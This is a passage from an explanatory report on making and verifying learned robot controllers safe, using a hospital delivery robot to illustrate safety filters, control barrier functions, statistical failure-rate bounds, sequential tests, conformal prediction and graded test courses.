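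The network's freedom depends on what engineers can prove about the safe controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that Simplex can let the network act only within the region from which the safe controller is certified to recover. If the maker can guarantee braking at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot must start braking 1.6 metres from the person, even if its brakes are much better. Jäger and colleagues reduce this caution by calculating the region for the robot's current situation as it runs, and by switching among several safe controllers. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

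*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee also requires the safe controller and the switching rule to run correctly in every cycle. If the computer hangs for a second while the robot is moving at full speed, the robot travels a metre along the corridor. The hospital should therefore ask whether these two parts share a computer with the network.

### Slowing down before the limit

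Simplex lets the robot drive at full speed until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. A *control barrier function* can make it slow down gradually instead. It is a barrier function like those used in proofs, but with the signs reversed: $h$ is zero or more in safe states and negative in the others. The filter then enforces

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive multiplier. So $h$ may fall, but no faster than $\alpha$ times its present value. As $h$ approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall. If $h$ starts at $h_0$, then after $t$ seconds it is at least $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$, which is never negative.

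For the hospital's half-metre rule, let $h$ be the distance to the person minus 0.5 metres, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. At 1.2 metres from a stationary person, $h$ is 0.7, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.7 metres per second. The filter leaves the speed unchanged if the network proposes 0.6 metres per second, but reduces it to 0.7 if the network proposes 1. A robot approaching at 1 metre per second starts to slow down 1.5 metres from the person. It is 0.87 metres away one second later and 0.55 metres away after three seconds.

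When the robot can move in several directions, many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the network's proposal:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,a)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state and $a$ is an action. If a robot that can move sideways heads diagonally towards someone, the filter reduces only the part of its velocity that points at the person, so the robot moves past them.

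The multiplier sets how cautious the robot is. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the robot would start slowing 2.5 metres from every person. A larger multiplier speeds up deliveries but leaves the robot less distance to brake.

### What filters do to learned policies

Several recent experiments with filters counted completed tasks as well as collisions. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from a moving hand and bring a fork to a mouth (on a printed face in the measured runs). *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested two *vision-language-action models*, learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In its tests, an obstacle always stood on the arm's direct route.

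*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) put a filter around a model of the same type in simulation. The filter protected the whole arm and whatever it held. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a humanoid walking near areas that represented people, and trained its walking policy together with a learned filter. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without the filter, then with it. Task success includes runs with collisions.

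| Experiment | Runs per condition | Runs without a violation | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, average | 30 per task, physical | 0% → 100% | 79% → 80% |
| Huang and colleagues, closing a drawer, model π0.5 | 20, physical | 0% → 100% | 45% → 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, closing a drawer, model GR00T N1.5 | 20, physical | 0% → 100% | 70% → 40% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, average | 1,600, simulated | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
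| Zhang and colleagues, walking | 4,096, simulated | 80.4% → 99.95% | 97% of the unfiltered score kept |

A maker could mislead a hospital without stating anything false by reporting that the first drawer robot succeeds in 45% of runs and that, with its filter on, it never collided. The 45% comes from runs without the filter, and the filtered robot closed the drawer only once in 20 attempts. A hospital should ask for the success and collision figures from the same runs, with the filter on.

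The losses occur mainly because the filter moves the robot into situations that its training data did not cover. Römer and colleagues avoid this with a filter that keeps the arm on the policy's planned path and only slows or stops it. In the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter but in 43% with a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions the policy could not recover from.

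Braking along the path doesn't help when an obstacle stays on it. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the training. They used the same number of demonstrations but had people perform the task along different routes, and the models with the filter then succeeded in 65% to 90% of runs. The filter was still needed. Without it, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and in only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

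*CBF-RL* (2025) applies a safety filter to a humanoid during training so that the finished policy can work without one. This may produce a good robot, but the deployer loses a simple component whose limits hold whatever the network does.

A filter can also raise task success by preventing collisions that would end the attempt, as a whole-arm filter did overall in the simulations by Wilkinson and colleagues. But in tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5% to 39%, in some cases because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. An earlier filter that protected only the end of the arm had higher overall success, at 68.1%, but three times as many collisions. The share of runs that were both successful and free of collisions was about the same for the two filters, at 52.1% and 54.4%. The whole-arm filter would suit a hospital where collisions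 matter more than late trays.

### Where the limit fails

The filter calculates $h$ from measurements, so it enforces the half-metre limit on the measured distance, which may differ from the true distance. If the scanner places a person 0.2 metres too far away, the robot may settle 0.3 metres from them. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from $h$, and the guarantee by Römer and colleagues assumes that the error is bounded.

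Corrections of this type don't help with an object that the sensors miss. Wilkinson and colleagues used simulated sensors with no noise, but they still list unseen obstacles among the reasons for their remaining collisions, along with held objects that slipped in the gripper. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, building on the principle that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to share a fault.

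A robot may also be unable to carry out the action the filter requires. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time. The basic barrier condition for the corridor robot assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. With a multiplier of 4, it lets the robot drive at 1 metre per second until it is 0.75 metres from the person. The robot needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 0.25 metres from the person.

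Zhang and colleagues also used their simulated humanoid to test a barrier filter based on a simplified model of this type. When they raised the multiplier from 0.1 to 5, the share of safe walks fell from 99.95% to 94.8%. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, had similar trouble with a physical humanoid, which does not follow speed commands exactly. With an ordinary barrier filter, the robot either hit an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach its goal. They recorded about six minutes of walking, trained a model of the difference between commanded and actual motion, and used it to correct the filter. The robot then got past the obstacle, but they do not say how many times they repeated the test.

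Computing time also matters. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that moves a four-legged robot's footsteps away from objects such as phones, packages and cables. The filter simulates the next few steps and searches for safer ones if it finds a collision. Doubling the number of search rounds from three to six should have improved the plans, but the number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from about 30 to nearly 50 because the plans were out of date by the time the robot used them.

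Two constraints may conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a nurse is 1.2 metres from the corridor robot and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The constraint allows the gap to shrink at no more than 0.7 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.7 metres per second or more. If a patient is standing just behind it, doing so would break the same rule for the patient. An ordinary barrier filter cannot resolve this conflict, so its designers have to decide beforehand which constraint to relax.

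A humanoid may topple if it stops suddenly, so stopping is not always the safe choice. Zhang and colleagues make their filter choose the action with the least predicted harm. When they pushed the simulated humanoid, it sometimes fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. It stayed out of that area in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without a filter. They claim no formal guarantee, because both the filter and the policy are learned.

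Some hazards are missing from $h$ because nobody has thought of them. If a robot carrying soup in a bowl 20 centimetres wide brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the surface tilts by about 6 degrees and the soup rises a centimetre at the rim, even before it sloshes. When a filter brakes to avoid hitting a visitor, the soup may therefore spill and scald the patient beside the robot. Once engineers know of this, they can cap braking at, say, 0.3 metres per second squared, but the robot then needs 1.67 metres to stop instead of 0.5. A charging cable on the floor is harder to deal with because it may lie below the scanner's beam. The filter by Shirwatkar and colleagues can steer feet around cables only because it receives the position of every obstacle in advance.

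Researchers have begun to train filters for hazards that are hard to write down. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. In one test, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled the sweets when its commands were unfiltered. With a learned filter that switched to a safe action, the arm hardly moved the bag. With one that smoothly adjusted the commands, it slid the bag along the table.

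*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the filter its constraint in words. On two tasks with 50 scenes each, robots working from camera images still collided in 46% to 72% of scenes, so a hospital can't yet rely on verbal instructions to make a robot act carefully.

### Can the filter itself surprise people?

A filter makes a robot's limits easier to predict but may make its next movement less predictable. Römer and colleagues warn that safety mechanisms change a policy's actions in ways it never met in training, "causing unpredictable behavior". For example, a robot may be halfway through a ward door when a visitor stops half a metre in front of it and a porter walks up behind. If any movement would bring it too close to one of them, it stays where it is. Staff see no obvious reason for it to block the door, and the visitor and porter, who could free it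 by stepping away, may be waiting for it to move. A filter can also make a robot jitter. Yang and colleagues had to smooth their barrier function because the commands could oscillate when the nearest obstacle changed.

Staff can learn a simple filter rule, such as that the robot won't move if moving would bring it within half a metre of someone, whereas nobody can teach them the network that chooses the robot's actions. A learned filter doesn't necessarily have this advantage, because its rule may be as obscure as the network it corrects.

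Designers can also make interventions easier to anticipate by having the robot only slow down or stop on its planned path, rather than swerve. Such a robot will still freeze in doorways, and Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles for later work. The hospital's integrator could prevent many of these freezes by having the robot enter a doorway only when the far side is clear, but it would still freeze if a visitor stepped into the gap after it had entered.

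A policy trained with the filter in place can learn which commands the filter will change. A policy whose commands the filter seldom changes will surprise people less often. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues found that the average score fell from 19.2 to 9 when they trained the policy without the filter.

The filter's rarest interventions may surprise staff the most. If it freezes the robot in a doorway on one delivery in 50, staff will see this happen 292 times a year and soon learn to step back. If it does so on one delivery in 5,000, it will happen about three times a year, probably in front of someone who has never seen it before. The hospital can ask the maker how often the filter intervened in trials, and in what circumstances, and then demonstrate the rare cases to its porters.

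## Estimating failure rates from repeated trials

A probabilistic model can predict how many trays the porters will have to fetch only if its probabilities are right. To estimate a failure rate directly, someone has to send the robot out many times and count the failures.

The hospital and the maker first need to agree on what counts as a failure. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% success on the first attempt. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing a vendor's policy without access to its code. It counts a run as failed if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its safety limits, so stopping early can't improve the robot's record. The hospital might count a delivery as failed if a porter has to fetch the tray, or if the robot moves while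 less than half a metre from someone.

### What a faultless record supports

Suppose the robot makes 200 trial deliveries without a failure. If every delivery fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

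The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. For 200 deliveries the bound is about 1.5%. The hospital's robot makes 280 deliveries a week, so 200 deliveries without a failure are still consistent with up to about four failures a week.

| Deliveries without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
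|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 39 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 16 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4 |
| 1,200 (one month) | 0.25% | 0.7 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1.5%, a run of 200 successes would happen at most 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.5%, because that probability would also depend on what people believed about the robot before the trial.

### When some deliveries fail

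With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the upper bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Two failures in 200 deliveries give an observed failure rate of 1% and an upper bound of 3.1%, or nearly nine failures a week. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the same reasoning to set both a lower and an upper bound, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate. The table's 13.9% upper bound on the failure rate for the same record is equivalent to a lower bound of 86.1% on the success rate, which is higher because the table puts the whole 5% on one side.

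Textbooks often give a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It is unreliable when the rate is near 0 or 100%, as deployers hope it will be. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the interval has zero width, which would mean the robot could never fail.

GS and colleagues accept a policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the rate the deployer can tolerate. If the hospital tolerates 2%, the robot passes with no failures in 149 deliveries, at most one in 236 or at most two in 313. The hospital has to choose one of these trials before testing starts. The shortest trial often rejects good robots. A robot that fails on only 0.5% of deliveries has a 47% chance of passing it, compared with 79% for the longest trial.

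Comparing two robots takes even more trials. According to Gao and colleagues, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. That is a lot of work in a laboratory where someone resets the scene by hand for each trial, but each hospital robot makes that many deliveries in nine days.

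### Are 200 deliveries really 200 trials?

The formulas assume that trials are independent. At 40 deliveries a day, the hospital's 200 deliveries take five days. If failures come from conditions that last all day, such as a faulty lift door or beds parked in the corridor, the hospital has in effect run only five independent trials, one per day. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper limit of 45% for the share of days that are bad.

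*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory jobs, has the same difficulty because each job starts from whatever state the previous one left. It therefore recommends treating a whole run as the statistical unit, or allowing for the dependence between jobs. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat two quantities as unknown, the failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. A broken-down bed that blocks one delivery and then the next would raise the second.

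The hospital's 200 deliveries are equivalent to somewhere between five and 200 independent trials. It can get stronger evidence from the same number of deliveries by making ten a day for 20 days, including weekends, instead of 40 a day for five.

### How robot papers test

Published success rates are usually based on far fewer trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, audited 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. Of the 89 that reported an experiment on a physical robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common number was 10. If a robot succeeds in five trials out of ten, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate runs from 19% to 81%.

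In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave confidence intervals. The one exception Arkhangelskiy found, outside that group, used 50 to 200 trials and did not tell the evaluators which policy was running. Statistical problems persist even in simulation, where trials are easy to run. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) audited popular simulated benchmarks and, according to Gao and colleagues, found that many reported improvements lacked statistical significance.

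Reporting the number of trials and an interval takes little space. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 20 successes in 30 trials at lifting the lid off a Petri dish, with an interval from 48.8% to 80.8%. The interval shows that the robot might fail half the time, which a maker's brochure giving only "67% success" would not show.

Abuelsamen proposes about 100 physical trials for each reported rate, enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. That is sensible for research papers but too imprecise for a hospital. A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day with a success rate of 90%, give or take ten points, might fail almost never or eight times a day.

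### Stopping early without cheating

*AnyRank* (2026) warns that watching the results come in and stopping when they look good raises the rate of false positives unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose the hospital requires 200 faultless deliveries in a row and lets the maker restart the count after every failure. A robot that fails on 2% of deliveries has less than a 2% chance of passing at the first attempt. With unlimited restarts it is certain to pass eventually, on average after about 2,800 deliveries, or ten weeks. For the same reason, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) rules out adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test and running the test again.

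A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks from the start. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare a new policy with an old one by keeping a running score of the evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials they update it:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The results $r$ range from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (task completed), and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair counts. $\xi$ can change from pair to pair but must be fixed before each pair's results are known. If the new policy is no better, the bracket averages at most 1, so $X$ has no tendency to grow and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check $X$ after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

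With $\xi$ at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. A tie leaves the score unchanged. If the hospital compares two versions of its robot's software, eight wins in a row for the new version bring the score to 25.6 and end the test. If the old version wins the first pair, the new one then needs ten wins in a row to end the test.

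On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated runs, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. Part of the reduction came from scoring partial progress. For example, a robot that carries a tray nine tenths of the way scores higher than one that never leaves its dock, whereas a count of completed deliveries records both as failures.

Arkhangelskiy gets a similar benefit by recording how long each success takes. Four vision-language-action policies controlled a robot arm that moved objects between bins. Comparing the full spread of completion times separated two pairs of similar policies within 30 runs per object, but did not separate the top two policies. A test that counted only successes would have needed 600 to 1,500 paired runs to detect a five-point difference, though Arkhangelskiy notes that how many runs this saves depends on the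 choice of comparison.

The hospital would soon learn from delivery times which of two robots is faster. It would learn much less from them about how often a robot never arrives or hits someone. To bound those rates, it still has to count these failures in repeated trials.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

A simulator can run thousands of deliveries overnight, but its success rate may be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a robot arm policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and in 47 of 50 real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct the simulator. They reproduce each of $n$ real trials in simulation, run $N$ further trials in simulation only, and estimate the real success rate as

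$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where $Y$ is a real result and $f$ a simulated one. Suppose the corridor robot succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. On 60 deliveries run both ways, it succeeds in 96% of the simulations but only 91% of the real trips. The simulator is five points too optimistic, so the corrected estimate is 90%.

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 60 pairs, so the method helps only if the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the real results $Y$. When real and simulated results are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5 for this to hold.

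Badithela and colleagues tested this with an arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, the method saved over 25% of the real trials. With a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials, however many simulated runs they added.

Even with a good robot, simulation may not reduce the number of real trials needed. If the robot never fails in the simulator, every $f$ is 1, so $Y-f$ varies exactly as much as $Y$. For example, simulating a ward without glass doors or broken-down beds can't reduce the number of real deliveries the hospital needs to learn how often those obstacles stop the robot.

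### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* samples executions of a model at random and counts how many violate the specification, whereas the model checkers used for proofs examine every execution. Statistical model checking can handle neural networks and complicated physics because it only needs to run the simulator.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build repeated trials into training. Their program draws a starting state and a series of disturbances, runs the policy and checks for violations. If it finds one, it adds that scenario to the training set and improves the policy. If the sampling ends without a violation, they can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. By the zero-failure formula, 2,995 runs without a violation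 are enough to bound that probability at 0.1% with 95% confidence. On a simulated quadrotor, they could verify a region of starting states this way that was 224 times as large as the one they could certify mathematically.

The result applies to scenarios drawn in the same proportions as the simulator drew them. Suppose one awkward junction accounts for 0.1% of the simulated trips and the robot fails there every time. The certificate may be correct, but if the hospital sends 5% of its trips through that junction, those trips will all fail.

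Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, state the two main assumptions, that the simulator matches the real dynamics exactly and that the runs are independent. They also derive wider bounds that remain valid if reality differs from the simulator by a specified amount. Using these bounds requires an estimate of that amount, which a hospital can seldom make without real trials.

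They also warn about choosing the best of several policies. Suppose a maker trains ten versions of a robot's software, each of which fails on 10% of deliveries, and tests each version 20 times. There is a 73% chance that at least one will score 20 out of 20. If the hospital sees only that version's record, it will think the robot is much more reliable than it is. The hospital should ask how many versions the maker tested, or test the chosen version again.

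### Conformal prediction

A failure rate describes many deliveries together. A nurse waiting for antibiotics wants to know when this one will arrive. *Conformal prediction* turns a record of past forecasting errors into a bound on the next error. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure, which for delivery times would go as follows:

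1. Take any forecast of arrival times, such as the one on the robot's display.
2. For $K$ past deliveries, record how many minutes after the forecast the robot arrived.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose $\delta$, the acceptable chance of being wrong, and calculate $m=(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up.
5. Use the $m$th smallest error as the bound for the next delivery.

Suppose nine deliveries arrived 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5 minutes late. For 80% confidence, $m$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 2.0 minutes. If the display shows 7:00, the tray has at least an 80% chance of reaching the nurse by 7:02. For 90% confidence, the bound is the ninth error, 3.5 minutes. For 95%, $m$ would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite bound. A finite bound at 95% requires at least 19 past deliveries.

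The procedure assumes only that the old and new errors are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. The bound is valid even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the forecast is poor, though a poor forecast makes the bound wide.

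Exchangeability fails if the hospital collects its errors in a quiet August and uses them in a January with full wards, or if the robot's wheels wear down. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all deliveries. If a tenth of deliveries run at night, a 90% guarantee could hold even if every night delivery exceeded the bound. A hospital that wants the guarantee to hold at night should compute a separate bound from night deliveries.

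The same procedure works with other scores. If engineers record how close each run came to breaking a requirement written in signal temporal logic, they can bound how close the next run will come.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures must be rarer than any practical trial could measure. Suppose the hospital will accept at most one serious injury from its robot in ten years, or one in 146,000 deliveries. To verify that rate by the rule of three, it would need about 438,000 deliveries without a serious injury, which would take one robot 30 years.

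In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that an assessor who starts with no information and sees a system run for $t$ hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. To give a system even a 50% chance of running that long without failing, an assessor would first have to see it complete a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good development practice, was too weak to make up for the missing test hours.

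Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

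One reply is that assessors always know something about a robot before they test it. They can combine the test results with a partial prior belief, as in the simulation of the underwater robot.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) does this for vehicles with *conservative Bayesian inference*. Of all the *priors* (probability distributions for the failure rate before testing) that fit the belief, the method uses the least favourable. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any trials, that the injury rate is no more than a tenth of the hospital's limit $b$. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at a tenth of the limit. It puts the other 10% just above the limit, because a robot that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose. After $n$ deliveries without an injury, the probability that the robot meets the limit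 is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-b/10)^n}{0.9\,(1-b/10)^n+0.1\,(1-b)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 121,000 deliveries, so the trial takes 8 years instead of 30. An assessor who starts only 80% sure needs 17 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that include failures, which matters for vehicles because even good ones have some accidents. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the amount of testing may become feasible if prior confidence is fairly high.

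The prior is the only reason fewer trials are needed, so it needs evidence of its own. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no trials, and the hospital is then relying on that person's opinion. The maker's good reputation would be weak evidence for the prior, but a proof that the robot stops before touching anyone would be reasonable evidence if measurements on the ward confirmed the proof's assumptions.

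Sites can also pool their records. A hundred hospitals with the same robot would complete 438,000 deliveries in about 16 weeks. Robotaxi operators can similarly use large fleets to measure crash rates that they couldn't measure with a single car. The pooled records apply to this hospital only if the other 99 resemble it.

### Whose deliveries were they?

All these methods assume no distribution shift between the trials and future deliveries. For example, a shift from mostly day trials to more night deliveries can change the upper bound as well as the average rate.

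Suppose the maker reports 200 faultless deliveries, 190 by day and ten at night. The 1.5% bound holds for a site with the same mix of day and night deliveries. The hospital makes half its deliveries at night, and after only ten faultless trials the night failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The hospital's overall rate could then be as high as 13%, or about five failures a day. If the maker had run 100 faultless trials by day and 100 at night, the hospital's bound would have been 1.5%. The hospital should therefore ask for results broken down by the conditions that matter on its wards, with the number of trials for each.

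The hospital can also check the maker's figure. If the maker claims a 1% failure rate and the hospital sees four failures in its first 100 deliveries, it has good reason to think that its site is harder than the maker's, because at a true rate of 1% that many failures would happen less than 2% of the time. Seeing fewer than four failures is weaker evidence that the claim holds at the site, because even at a true rate of 3%, 100 deliveries would produce four or more failures only about 35% of the time. With a short trial, the hospital can detect a failure rate much higher than the maker's, but it will often miss one that is moderately higher.

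The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires that testing use the same version as the reliability claim. If the maker installs an update after the 150th of 200 faultless deliveries, only the last 50 tested the robot that the hospital now has, and they support a bound of 5.8%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 would support. The earlier 150 are still useful evidence if an engineer can show that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour, for instance because it changed only the screen. This is very hard to show after the navigation network has been retrained, so the hospital should have the maker announce such updates in advance and should restart its count after each one.

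## Measuring how far conditions can change before a robot fails

A failure rate applies to the mix of conditions in the trials, but conditions on a ward change. The cleaners may switch to a new floor polish, or the hospital may dim its lights at night. To judge whether the robot will still work, the hospital needs to know the robot's *margin*, which is how far conditions can change before it fails.

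Engineers measure how close a robot is to failing in two ways. The margin in behaviour is how close a run came to breaking a requirement. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and its closest approach was 0.62 metres, the margin is 0.12 metres. The margin in conditions is how much the light, floor friction, load or crowding can change before the robot fails. If the robot needs 50 lux to see people and the ward's night lights provide 60, the margin is 10 lux.

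Two robots with the same success rate can have different margins in both behaviour and conditions. Suppose robots A and B each make 200 deliveries on the ward without a failure. Robot A relies on a camera that cannot detect people below 50 lux, and it stays at least 0.9 metres from everyone. Robot B uses a laser scanner that works in the dark, but it once passed a patient at 0.52 metres. If the minimum safe distance is 0.5 metres, A's margin in behaviour is 0.4 metres and B's is 0.02. But if the hospital dims its night lights from 60 lux to 40, A will start to fail while B will keep working.

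### Scoring how close a run came to a violation

To get a number from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, engineers turn each comparison in the formula into a difference, so "$d\ge 0.5$" becomes $d-0.5$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take the smallest value, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest. The result is the run's *robustness score*, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it. For "always stay 0.5 metres away" during a ten-minute delivery, the score is

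$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 600}\big(d(t)-0.5\big)$$

or the smallest clearance minus half a metre. A run with a closest approach of 0.62 metres scores 0.12, and one with a closest approach of 0.45 scores −0.05. A score of 0.12 means that every distance in the run could have been up to 0.12 metres shorter without breaking the rule.

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines such scores in time as well as in space. If a tray is due within 600 seconds and arrives after 560, it could have come 40 seconds later and still met the requirement.

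The score can mislead when a formula mixes quantities such as speed and distance. A more realistic version of the half-metre rule applies only while the robot is moving, so it requires that "the robot is stationary or the distance is at least 0.5 metres". Its score at each moment is the larger of $-v$ and $d-0.5$. If the robot passes 0.2 metres from a patient at 0.05 metres per second, the two values are −0.3 and −0.05, and the score is −0.05. The run looks like a marginal violation, although the robot was far too close. A parked robot with a visitor leaning on it scores exactly zero, which looks borderline even though the rule doesn't apply to a stationary robot. The hospital can avoid both problems by recording the smallest clearance while the robot is moving.

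The score also depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a robot that passes one person at 0.62 metres gets the same score as one that passes twenty people at that distance. Like a safety filter, it relies on the measured distance, so the hospital should check the robot's scanner against an independent measurement, such as a ceiling camera or marks on the floor.

### Courses that get harder in steps

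The most direct way to measure how far conditions can change before a robot fails is to make a task harder until it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed test courses for this purpose for response robots, which search collapsed buildings or inspect suspicious packages. The robot repeatedly crosses gaps, hurdles, slopes or stairs of one size before the testers move to a harder setting. ASTM International publishes the test methods as standards.

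A hospital can do the same with the gap between the corridor floor and the lift. If the widest gap in the building is 20 millimetres, and the robot crosses a 30-millimetre gap ten times out of ten but gets stuck at 40, the margin appears to be at least 10 millimetres. Ten successes can't rule out a high failure rate, so the hospital should repeat the test many more times at the gap sizes in its building.

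Testers can grade pushes as well as obstacles. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) follows a method that an ASTM subcommittee is drafting for legged robots, in which a 500-gram steel ball swings like a pendulum into a standing four-legged robot. The ball always starts from the same height, but it strikes a slightly different spot each time because the robot's posture varies. Repeated swings therefore give a failure rate for one strength of push. To find a margin, testers would have to run further series with the ball released from greater heights. Raising the release point from half a metre to one metre above the point of impact would increase the ball's energy on impact from about 2.5 joules to about 4.9.

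ISO 18646-5:2026, approved on 24 July, is the first international standard for legged robots, according to Li (2026) in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*. Li writes that it covers stairs, slopes and obstacles because a robot that walks well on flat ground may not do as well on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) describes it as a set of methods for specifying and evaluating how legged robots move, and states that it is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. According to ISO's summary of the final draft, the standard also does not specify which kinds of performance to test for a given type of robot. A maker could therefore test a robot dog on flat ground but not on stairs, so the hospital should ask which tests the maker ran.

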